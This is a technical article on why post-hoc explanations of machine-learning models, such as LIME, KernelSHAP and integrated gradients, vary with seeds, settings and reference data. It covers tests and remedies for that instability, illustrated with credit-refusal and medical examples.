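# Why post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models are not robust: surrogate models, sampling and worst-case tests

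## How post-hoc explanations are made and what robustness means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's prediction, produced by a separate method after training. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these explanations because many models, especially neural networks, are too complex for anyone to tell from their inner workings why they made a prediction. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, send the model artificial inputs, record its outputs, and work out how much each feature of the original input contributed to the prediction. The result depends partly on factors unrelated to the model, such as which artificial inputs are randomly generated. In the loosest sense, an explanation is robust if it stays much the same when such factors change.

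*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German Credit, a public dataset of about a thousand loan applicants. A neural network refuses a loan, with high confidence, to an applicant called Alice. SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan duration as the top three features. A second run, with the same trained model and the same application, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history as the top three instead. Such a complete change is unusual for this dataset and type of model, where the feature with the highest average score came first in about 96–97% of runs, but on a larger credit dataset the share fell to 70%.

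American lenders have a legal reason to care which list is right. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor who turns an applicant down must state the "principal reasons", which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal consumer-finance regulator said in 2022 that complex algorithms do not weaken this duty. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty still stands, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The rules do not prescribe a single way to choose the reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates. If Alice wants to apply again, she might ask for a smaller or shorter loan based on the first list, or build up her savings based on the second.

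### Models, attributions and surrogates

A model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) of d features, here the entries of a loan application, and returns a numerical prediction f(x), such as the probability that the applicant will default. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the partial derivatives of f at x, one per feature. Each is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature alone changes slightly. An attribution is a list of scores φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) for how much each feature contributed to this one prediction. For an image, each pixel or patch gets a score, and the list is called an attribution map.

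A surrogate model g is a simple model, usually linear, that an explanation method fits to the outputs of the explained model f around one input. A person can read the coefficients of g, but how well they describe f depends on the explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the behaviour of f.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, set out what it does with a table of numbers:

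1. LIME splits the range of each feature into bins, by default four, at the quantiles of the training data. To make an artificial input, or probe point, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from inside that bin. It repeats this n times.
2. It sends each probe point xᵢ to the model and records the output f(xᵢ).
3. It recodes each probe point as a row of ones and zeros, zᵢ, with a one wherever the feature falls in the same bin as in the explained input x.
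4. It gives each probe point a weight that falls with distance from x. In Garreau and von Luxburg's version this is wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖² / 2ν²), where ‖xᵢ − x‖ is the ordinary distance and ν is the bandwidth, the setting that fixes how fast the weight falls.
5. It fits a linear model g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d to the weighted points and reports β₁, …, β_d as the attribution.

The zeros stand for words that LIME has deleted from a text or patches it has greyed out in an image. The rest of the procedure is the same.

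The fit in the last step minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g).

The sum measures how badly the surrogate misses the model's outputs, and misses near x cost more than misses far away. Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, so that the reader gets a short list; the default in the LIME software is a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the coefficients. With no penalty, the minimum has a closed form. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the equation ZᵀWZβ = ZᵀWf, and hence

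β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWf.

Here Z is a matrix with one row per probe point. Each row has a one for the intercept β₀, followed by the ones and zeros of zᵢ. Zᵀ is Z with rows and columns swapped. W is a square matrix with the weights w₁, …, w_n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, f is the column of the n recorded outputs, and β is the column of coefficients, including the intercept. The inverse exists only if the probe points with meaningful weight differ enough from one another. If the bandwidth is tiny, only points in the same bins as x have meaningful weight. Their rows in Z are all ones, so the regression cannot separate the features' effects. A ridge penalty adds a constant to the diagonal entries of ZᵀWZ that correspond to the features, which makes the equation solvable and pulls their coefficients towards zero.

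With a single feature, the formula gives β₁ as the weighted average output of the probe points inside x's bin minus the weighted average output of those outside it. Suppose two points fall inside, with outputs 0.80 and 0.60 and weights 0.9 and 0.3, and two fall outside, with outputs 0.50 and 0.25 and weights 0.4 and 0.1. The averages are 0.75 and 0.45, so the coefficient is 0.30. If the second point inside the bin had landed where the model's output is 0.80, the coefficient would have been 0.35, even though the model's prediction for the applicant would have been the same.

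The example also shows where LIME's instability can enter. A new seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) changes the rows of Z and the outputs in f, a new bandwidth changes W, and new bins change the meaning of every column. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore treat β as a random quantity. Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples. Weighting should limit the influence of distant points, but it does not determine how much the nearby points vary from one draw to the next, and with many features few points may be near. Ribeiro and colleagues were more cautious about fidelity. They wrote that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model bends sharply even close to x, though the weighted error of the fit can reveal this.

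### KernelSHAP

SHAP is based on the game theory problem of how a team should divide its earnings among its members. The features are the team, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and a typical one. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched on, taken over every order in which the features can be switched on one at a time.

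Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the division with an example. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while a past delinquency raises it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. In half of all orders, the credit history comes after the heavy use and is assigned the whole 4; in the other half, it is assigned nothing. Its average is therefore 2, and the same is true of the heavy use. A notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries, although correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. These values are exact, so more sampling would not change them.

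Most models need a value in every field, so computing such effects on a real model requires defining what it means to switch a feature off. SHAP uses values from reference data (also called background data), a sample of other cases. For a set S of features that are switched on, it keeps x's values for S, fills the remaining fields from a row of the reference data, and queries the model. It does this for each row and averages the predictions to get v(S). This is the average prediction on the reference data when no features are on, and f(x) when all of them are.

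Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one can recover the Shapley values by the same kind of regression that LIME uses. Each row of Z now marks a subset of features as on or off, the recorded outputs are the values v(S), the complexity penalty disappears, and the weight of a subset with s of the d features switched on is

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

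where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three gets weight 1/4 and a subset of two gets 1/8. The weight depends only on the size of the subset, so KernelSHAP, as Lundberg and Lee named the method, has no bandwidth to set. Subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full count most, because they show what one feature does almost alone or as almost the last to arrive.

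For the empty and the full subset the formula divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee read this as an infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. From this follows the rule

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − (average of f over the reference data).

A reader can check the rule, but passing the check is weak evidence for an explanation. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, runs with different reference samples ranked the features differently, even though their totals matched to numerical precision once the average prediction was added back. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) similarly argues that, in refusal notices, an exact sum shows that the scores account for the chosen comparison, but not whether that comparison was suitable.

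KernelSHAP randomly samples reference rows, and it also samples subsets of features when there are too many to evaluate them all. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, but Hwang and colleagues used at most 1,024 per explanation. Each subset needs a query for every reference row, so with their 100 rows, 1,024 subsets take about 100,000 queries for one applicant. With ten features or fewer, that limit covers every subset, and only the choice of rows is random.

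### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

Someone with access to the inside of a neural network can do without probe points of this kind. The simplest such attribution, which Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, give as their first example, is the gradient itself: φ = ∇f(x). Its weakness is that a slope at one point can be near zero for a feature that mattered a great deal on the way there. Integrated gradients, a refinement, picks a neutral baseline input b, such as a black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from b to x:

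φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt.

These scores sum to f(x) − f(b), much like SHAP's, but with one baseline instead of a reference sample. Neither method needs random draws, so a second run gives the same map. Both can still change sharply when the input changes slightly if the network has high curvature, so that its gradient changes quickly from point to point.

### Four things called robustness

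An attribution can therefore be written as φ = E(f, x, s, h, R), where E is the explanation procedure, f the model, x the input being explained, s the seed, h the settings and R the reference data. People who say that an explanation is or is not robust may be referring to changes in any of these five inputs.

| Robustness to | What changes | What stays the same | What a different attribution indicates |
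|---|---|---|---|
| the seed | the random draw of probe points or feature subsets | model, input, settings, reference data | sampling noise, which more samples reduce |
| settings | bandwidth, bins, penalty | model, input, reference data | dependence on a choice that the user must justify |
| small input changes | the explained input, slightly | model, settings, and (nearly) the prediction | different explanations for cases with the same outcome |
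| a changed model or changed reference data | a retrained model, or another comparison sample | the explained input and the settings | possibly nothing wrong: the explanation has a new object |

For the changes in the last row, different explanations may be correct, since two equally accurate models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across 100 credit models that differ only in their training seed, so its results combine variation from the models and from the explainer. Hwang and colleagues tested new training seeds and new explainer seeds separately. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP on their smaller datasets, and rerunning SHAP changed them more on the larger ones. New reference data also changes what the scores explain, because they then account for the distance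 from a different average. The difference between Alice's two lists belongs partly to the first row and partly to the last, because the new explainer seed in that experiment also changed the reference data, and so whom SHAP compared her with.

In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on attacks against explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) found that researchers use the same key phrase for different notions. Their clearest example is "attributional robustness". For one group of researchers, it means that the difference between two explanations never exceeds a fixed multiple K of the distance between the two inputs. For two other groups, it means that any input within a distance δ of x, and with the same predicted class, has an explanation within a fixed tolerance ε of the explanation for x. The first condition implies the second whenever ε is at least Kδ. The second does not imply the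 first, because it lets two almost identical inputs have explanations that differ by the full tolerance, while the first requires the difference to shrink with the distance. A guarantee under one definition can therefore be of little use to someone who needs the other.

The clause about the predicted class is needed because, if a small change turns a refusal into an approval, the two explanations explain different decisions and shouldn't be expected to agree. Requiring the same class is still a loose condition, since a default probability can move from 0.55 to 0.95 without changing the predicted class. Baniecki and Biecek write the requirement as f(x) ≈ f(x′), which means the output itself must stay about the same.

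### Accident and manipulation

The changes described so far happen by chance or through someone's honest choice. Much of the research on small input changes and changed models instead assumes an adversary, and Noppel and Wressnegger classify the attacks by what the adversary can alter.

In input manipulation, the adversary alters the input x, usually by an amount too small to notice. In model manipulation, the adversary alters the trained weights or builds another model, while keeping the accuracy about the same or the predictions identical. In system manipulation, the adversary can change any part of the system, including the explainer. For example, a lender could decide with a biased model and take the published explanations from an unbiased surrogate. Comparing predictions before and after would not expose this, because the lender can leave them unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek classify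 attacks slightly differently, by whether they change the data, the model or both, and they include biased sampling of the data used to compute an explanation.

Attacks also differ in their aim. The adversary may keep the prediction and change the explanation, keep the explanation and change the prediction, or change both. The first aim matters most for robustness, and an honest evaluator can run the same search to learn how bad an explanation could get. Manipulation does not always take technical skill. A provider can manipulate the system just by rerunning a noisy explainer with different random seeds until the list looks convenient. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work on how the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations lets providers select ones that are hard to contest.

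### An order for the tests

Users can rely on an explanation only if it is stable, but they also need separate evidence that it is faithful to the model. A method that returned the same scores for every input would pass any stability test without explaining anything.

It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, which is to repeat the explanation with new seeds and everything else fixed. This shows how much of the result is sampling noise, a figure that every later comparison needs. The second test is to vary the bandwidth and the other settings. If the ranking changes by more than the noise, it depends on the choice of settings, and someone has to justify that choice. An explanation can pass both tests and still rest on poor probe points or reference data, so the third step is to examine these and ask whether the model's outputs on them are informative about its behaviour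 on real cases.

A worst-case search looks for a nearby input where the prediction stays the same but the attribution changes. It is worth running only after the explainer has been checked for noise, because otherwise it may pick up random variation in the explainer instead of a real effect of the input. A genuine case shows that the explanation is not robust at the input being tested, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was weak. The remedy depends on which test failed. For instance, drawing more samples reduces noise but does not fix a badly chosen reference sample.

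## Repeating the explanation to measure sampling noise

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested how much LIME's explanations vary with the seed, using a random forest that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, with 1,000 probe points per run, and listed the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and their order changed between runs.

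### Why two runs differ

A trained model normally returns the same output for the same probe point, so two runs differ because LIME draws different points and the surrogate does not fit them exactly. If the model's output were a constant plus a fixed amount for every feature in the same bin as the explained input, any sufficiently varied sample would give practically the same coefficients, and the seed would hardly matter. Real models do not have this form. Even a model that is linear in the original features is not linear in LIME's ones and zeros, because its output varies inside each bin. Every probe point therefore has a residual, which is the model's output minus the best surrogate's. If a sample happens to contain high residuals where a feature is in the explained input's bin and low ones where it is not, that feature's coefficient comes out too large.

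Shortening the list of features adds to the variation. LIME often selects features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, so small changes in two estimates can cause one feature to replace another. Zhou and colleagues add that the lasso tends to select spurious features early.

### How the error falls with the number of samples

Garreau and von Luxburg proved how fast the noise shrinks in a simplified case, where the explained model is linear, the probe points follow a normal distribution and the regression has no penalty. Write β̂ for the coefficients from n probe points and β for the values they approach as n grows. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − η,

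‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ C · √(log(1/η) / n).

The constant C depends on the steepness of the model, the spread of the probe points, the bandwidth and the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many probe points, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

The initial size of the error depends on the matrix ZᵀWZ from LIME's regression. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) starts from the textbook formula for the covariance of weighted regression coefficients, σ²(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹, where σ² is the residual variance. The inverse becomes large when two columns of Z are nearly collinear, meaning they carry almost the same information. If two columns have correlation r, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.9, the variance is 5.3 times as large and the standard error is 2.3 times as large.

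For numerical tables, LIME draws each feature independently, so two columns correlate strongly only by chance, in a small sample. A more likely problem is a column that hardly varies because almost all or almost none of the weighted points fall in the same bin as the explained input. Such a column is nearly collinear with the intercept. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, if a share α of the total weight falls in the input's bin for a feature, that feature contributes a factor of 1/(α(1 − α)), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and about 21 when α is 0.95.

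The error also grows when only a few points have meaningful weight. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is a common measure of this. If 50 of 1,000 probe points have weight 1 and the other 950 have weight 0.01, the effective sample size is about 71, even though the explanation required 1,000 model queries. More features make the problem worse. If the bandwidth equals the spread of the probe points, the average weight in Garreau and von Luxburg's setting is at most 1/32 with ten features and about 1/1,000 with twenty.

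The published bounds from such theorems are far too pessimistic for calculating the necessary number of samples. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) derives a sufficient sample size that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. At the software's default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential alone exceeds 10⁶⁹, while the default number of samples is 5,000. A bound in *GLIME* (2023) contains the factor 2^(4d), which is about 10²⁴ for 20 features. Samples this large guarantee a small error, but much smaller ones may also achieve it. When Garreau and von Luxburg repeated LIME 20 times on a linear model of house prices with 13 features, the coefficients clustered around their predicted values with only 1,000 probe points per run. The square-root rule is useful for planning, but users have to measure the error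 by repeating the explanation.

### When two features swap places

Most readers look at the order of the features, which a small error can change if two coefficients are close. Suppose that with unlimited probe points LIME would give the credit amount a coefficient of 0.30 and the loan duration 0.27. With 500 probe points, each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, and the two errors are independent. The difference between the estimates is 0.03 on average, with a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057. The average difference is 0.53 standard errors, so if the errors are normally distributed, the loan duration gets the larger coefficient in about 30% of runs.

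With 5,000 probe points, the standard errors shrink by a factor of √10, to 0.013 for each coefficient and 0.018 for the difference. The gap is now 1.68 standard errors, and the features swap order in about 5% of runs. Reducing that to 1% would take about 9,600 points. If the gap were a tenth as large, reaching either rate would take a hundred times as many points, and if the true coefficients were equal, no number of points would make the order stable.

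If two people each run the explanation once, the chance that they disagree is higher than the chance that a given one of them is wrong, because either may get the less common order. In the example, they disagree 42% of the time with 500 points and 9% of the time with 5,000.

The tumour data show a similar pattern. In a set of 20 LIME runs by Zhou and colleagues, the same two features always took the top two places, but only 61% of the pairs of runs had the same top feature. This implies that one feature came first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

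Explanations of models with many features are especially prone to swaps because their coefficients lie close together. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 variables, many features received low coefficients and almost all looked equally important. They attribute this to the distance weights. With so many variables, all probe points are about equally far from the explained input, so the weights can no longer favor nearby points.

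### Subsets in KernelSHAP

The number of feature subsets in KernelSHAP doubles with each added feature and reaches 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 with 20 features. A limit of 1,024 subsets, which Hwang and colleagues used in the experiments with Alice's loan, would cover about one in a thousand of these. Users who do not set a limit get the SHAP library's default, which they should look up in the documentation for their version and record with the result.

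Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, criticised KernelSHAP for giving no guidance on how many subsets are enough. Its estimates are hard to analyse because the random subsets affect both the matrix that must be inverted in the regression and the column of outputs. Covert and Lee built a version that calculates the matrix exactly and samples only the column. They proved that this version is unbiased and that its variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of sampled subsets, so the same square-root rule applies as for LIME.

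They then ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census-income dataset. The original had almost no bias and a much lower variance, so they recommend it despite its weaker theory. Its variance is probably lower because it uses the same subsets in both parts of the calculation, which lets some of the errors cancel. If the features' effects were additive, the errors would cancel completely.

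A new seed can also change the reference rows, as it did for Alice. To isolate the noise from sampling subsets, users should save one set of reference rows and reuse it in every run. A separate experiment can then vary the rows.

### How to run the test

The studies above used between 20 and 250 repetitions, and 20 is a reasonable start. A standard deviation estimated from 20 runs is typically within about 16% of its true value. Rare swaps take more runs to find. If two features never swap in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence; with 100 runs the limit is 3%. A practical procedure is:

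1. Fix the model, the input, the settings and any reference rows, and choose the seeds in advance.
2. Run the explainer 20 times with the number of samples intended for actual use. Keep the coefficients of all features, including those that a short list would leave out.
3. For each feature, calculate the mean and standard deviation of its coefficient. The mean plus or minus two standard deviations is roughly the range in which a single run will fall.
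4. Compare the lists, both by which features they contain and by their order.
5. For any two features whose order matters, calculate the average gap Δ between their coefficients and the standard deviation D of that gap across runs. To reduce swaps to about 5%, the number of samples per run should be about n(1.645 · D/Δ)², where n is the present number.
6. Repeat the test with that number and new seeds. Stop when the result meets the target, or when the cost reaches a limit set beforehand, and in that case report the two features as tied.

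In the invented example, step 5 gives about 4,800 probe points. Calculating D from the gaps accounts for any correlation between the two estimates. The answer is still approximate, because 20 runs do not determine Δ exactly. Using new seeds in step 6 reduces the risk of stopping because of one lucky batch. The first batch is still useful, because averaging its 20 runs of 500 points is about as precise as a single run with 10,000 points, as long as the averaging comes before any feature selection.

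For step 4, Zhou and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. Visani and colleagues' Variables Stability Index divides by the length of the list instead, which gives 4/5, or 80 on their scale of 0 to 100, so scores on the two indices are not interchangeable. Both indices ignore order. Calculating them for the top feature, then the top two, and so on partly solves this. Another option is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If two lists of five are identical, swapping two neighbouring features in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

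Visani and colleagues pair their index with a Coefficients Stability Index, which tests whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs. The two indices can differ, because the same five features may appear in every run with very different coefficients. For a refusal notice with room for four reasons, the comparison between the fourth and fifth features matters most.

### Reducing the noise or reporting it

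S-LIME builds the stopping rule into LIME. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, and at each step it compares the two candidates that correlate best with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Write c₁ and c₂ for the two correlations and V for the variance that one probe point contributes to their difference. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

c₁ − c₂ > Z √(2V/n),

where Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because the question is whether a second run would give the same order, and both runs are noisy. If the gap reaches only Z′ standard errors, S-LIME increases the sample to n(Z/Z′)² and starts again. A gap of 0.84 standard errors at 1,000 points, for example, calls for about 3,800. Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit on the sample, since two equally important features would otherwise keep the procedure running indefinitely.

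The table gives the average Jaccard index over all pairs of 20 runs. The tumour is the one described above, and the patient example uses a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points. LIME treats these as 600 separate features.

| Top features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Patient, LIME | Patient, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
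| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME used 1,000 probe points in these runs, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the larger sample. S-LIME's advantage is that it works out how large a sample each case needs. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit this kind of network, however stable the list of features is.

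Another approach is to report the uncertainty of a single run. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*. Both methods give each score a 95% credible interval, a range that should contain the settled value 95% of the time. They tested this by computing intervals from 100 probe points and checking whether they contained the scores from 10,000. Across 13 tests on tables and images, BayesLIME's intervals did so 91–97% of the time and BayesSHAP's 88–98%, so some of the BayesSHAP intervals are too narrow. With the same probe points and weights, the central estimates are identical to those of LIME and KernelSHAP, so the intervals show the noise but don't reduce it.

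The same calculation predicts how many more probe points an interval of a given size needs. After S initial points, the estimate at the 95% level is

G = 4σ² / [w̄ · (W/1.96)²] − S,

where σ² is the weighted mean squared error of the surrogate, w̄ the average weight and W the target. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but the formula sets it to 1.96 standard deviations, which is the distance from the centre to one edge. With σ² = 0.04, w̄ = 0.5, W = 0.02 and 200 initial points, G is about 2,900. Halving W raises it to about 12,100.

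The number of probe points needed varies widely between inputs, so a single default will be wasteful for some and inadequate for others. Slack and colleagues estimated that images of the handwritten digit 4 need 200 to 5,000 points at the loosest target they tried and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (Slack, 2022) gives the example of an image that needs 7,634 points for an interval of width 0.01.

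Slack and colleagues use focused sampling to reduce the number of model queries. After a first fit, they generate a batch of candidate points, calculate how uncertain the surrogate is about each, and query the model mostly on the uncertain ones. On photographs of French bulldogs, the quality of the fit stabilised after a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling. They report an overall speed-up of at most a factor of two. They also report that their methods are 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP, but they measured this by comparing explanations of slightly different inputs, so it does not show how much explanations vary between seeds.

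For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee propose paired sampling. Whenever the explainer draws a subset of features, it also evaluates the complement, in which every feature is switched from on to off or from off to on. Each feature is on in exactly one of the two, so one member of the pair always contributes zero to the sum that the method uses for that feature. The covariance of the two contributions is therefore zero or negative. Their errors tend to offset each other, and each sum is at least as precise as with the same number of unpaired queries. For the Shapley values themselves, Covert and Lee's full guarantee requires an extra condition on the model and applies to their unbiased version of KernelSHAP, though the original improved by a similar amount in experiments. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing also helps the original method and gives an example in which 256 samples produce very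 accurate estimates on average. Pairing requires no extra queries, but it does not reduce the variation that comes from drawing new reference rows.

Deterministic variants remove the random draw, so repeating the explanation gives the same result. In 2021 Zafar and Khan published a version of LIME that replaces the random probe points with existing training cases, chosen by clustering and nearest neighbours. Visani and colleagues point out that it may approximate the model badly where there are few training cases, and that people without access to the training data cannot use it.

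Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos reduce each run to a single number in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*. Their framework, FISCAR, ranks the features by the size of their scores and switches them on one at a time, largest first. After each step, it squares the difference between the original prediction and the model's average output with only those features on. The single number is the sum of these squares. If the prediction is 0.8 and the outputs after one, two and three features are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the sum is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.10. A ranking that puts the influential features first restores the prediction sooner and gets a smaller sum.

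The spread of this number over repeated runs measures the noise. Tang and colleagues made LIME noisier by giving it only 10% of the background data, and SHAP noisier by sampling 20% of the subsets instead of 80%. Over 100 runs per case, the interval containing 95% of the totals was wider on average under the noisier setting on all three datasets. A single number is convenient for monitoring many explanations, but it can hide the change that matters to an applicant. If two features restore the prediction equally well, swapping them changes the first reason on the notice but not the total.

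Tang and colleagues also use the variance over 20 runs to detect tampering. Some manipulated models behave differently on artificial inputs, which makes the total fluctuate more. On two datasets, FISCAR flagged 84% to 100% of manipulated cases. They set the threshold using examples of the same attack and report no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how the method would perform on an unfamiliar model. Still, unusually high variation between seeds may be a reason to examine the model as well as draw more samples.

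### Whether more samples solve the problem

Taking more samples solves the problem of sampling noise, except for ties, whereas fixing the seed only hides it. In the invented example, a fixed seed with 500 probe points has a 30% chance of producing the wrong order, and if it does, every later run will repeat the mistake. Saving the seed is good practice because it lets someone else reproduce the result, but agreement between runs with the same seed is not evidence of stability. Agreement between runs of a deterministic explainer is not evidence either, because the explainer always gives the same answer for the same input.

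Neither remedy removes bias, the error that remains without sampling noise. Slack and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the coefficients, which falls to zero as the number of probe points grows, from the misfit between the linear surrogate and the model, which more probe points don't remove. If the model curves sharply around the input, a larger sample only makes the estimate of a poor linear approximation more precise.

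In one experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a simple model, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose two features have equally strong and opposite effects. With 10,000 probe points per run, LIME's coefficients settle around 11.4 and −4.1, although a reader might expect them to be the same size. Every run ranks the first feature far above the second, and the result would pass any test based on changing the seed. More repetitions cannot correct the imbalance, because it comes from the positions of the bins and from the bandwidth.

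## Varying the neighbourhood and settings of the surrogate

Changing the bandwidth can make the imbalance worse. Garreau and von Luxburg obtained the coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1 for f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ at a bandwidth of 1, for an input that also had eight features the model ignores. When they changed only the bandwidth, to 0.53, and again ran LIME 20 times, the second feature's coefficient shrank to about zero, like those of the eight ignored features, while the first stayed well away from zero. A reader would conclude from these explanations that the second feature does not affect the prediction, and drawing more probe points would only reinforce that error.

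### Why a feature vanishes

The single-feature rule, weighted average output inside the input's bin minus that outside, holds for each feature separately in Garreau and von Luxburg's setting, because the features of the probe points are independent and the weight is a product of one factor per feature. For a linear model with slope a, the coefficient is therefore

β = a × (weighted mean of the feature inside the bin − weighted mean outside it).

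Suppose the probe points' values t follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the explained input has the value x. Multiplying the normal curve by the weight exp(−(t − x)²/2ν²) gives another normal curve, p, with mean and variance

m = (ν²μ + σ²x) / (ν² + σ²) and s² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²).

The weighted mean m always lies between μ and x. A large bandwidth ν leaves it near μ, and a small one pulls it towards x. If the bin runs from l to u and contains a share α of the total weight, the mean inside it is m + s²[p(l) − p(u)]/α and the mean outside is m − s²[p(l) − p(u)]/(1 − α). Subtracting one from the other gives Garreau and von Luxburg's result:

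β = a · s² · [p(l) − p(u)] / (α(1 − α)).

The coefficient is zero when the curve is equally high at both edges of the bin. A normal curve is symmetric, so this happens when m falls exactly in the middle of the bin, c = (l + u)/2. The means inside and outside are then equal, however steep the slope. Setting m = c and solving for the bandwidth gives the critical value

ν² = σ² (x − c) / (c − μ).

With μ = 0 and σ² = 1, the third quarter of the normal distribution is a bin from 0 to 0.674, and its middle is 0.337. For an input value of 0.43, ν² = 0.093/0.337 = 0.276, so the critical bandwidth is about 0.525. The table applies the formula to a feature with slope 10.

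| Bandwidth | Weighted mean of all points | Mean inside the bin | Mean outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 | −1.4 |
| 0.525 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.33 | −0.01 | 3.3 |
| very large | 0 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 4.3 |

Below the critical bandwidth, the coefficient has the wrong sign. The input is closer to the upper edge of its bin than to the lower one, so at a narrow bandwidth most of the points outside the bin that still have appreciable weight lie above it, where the model's output is higher. LIME then shows the feature as lowering the prediction, although the output rises with the feature everywhere.

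A critical bandwidth exists only if the input is farther from the mean than the middle of its bin is. With four bins, this applies to inputs in the outer halves of the two central bins. Together, these halves hold about 24% of the values of a normally distributed feature. In this setting, the lowest bin has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so their coefficients can't vanish in this way.

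### The number of bins

LIME's software calculates the weights differently. It counts the features k whose bin differs from the input's, and gives the probe point the weight exp(−k/2ν²). When Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed this version, they had to revise part of their earlier conclusion. For a linear model, the coefficient is now

β = a × (mean of the feature in the input's bin − average of its means in the other bins).

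The bandwidth cancels out because every point outside the bin has its weight reduced by the same factor for this feature, however far it lies from the edge. Changing the bandwidth therefore does not change the mean outside the bin. With the default weights, no choice of bandwidth can make a linear model's feature disappear from the explanation.

The number of bins can still change a LIME explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times, with 5,000 probe points per run, on a linear model of ten features whose training data were spread evenly between −10 and 10. Going from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero. Each coefficient is roughly the feature's slope times the difference between the mean of the bin containing the input and the average of the other bins' means. With four bins, an input value of 1 falls between 0 and 5, where the mean is 2.5. The other three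 bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the same input falls between −2 and 2, where the mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is zero.

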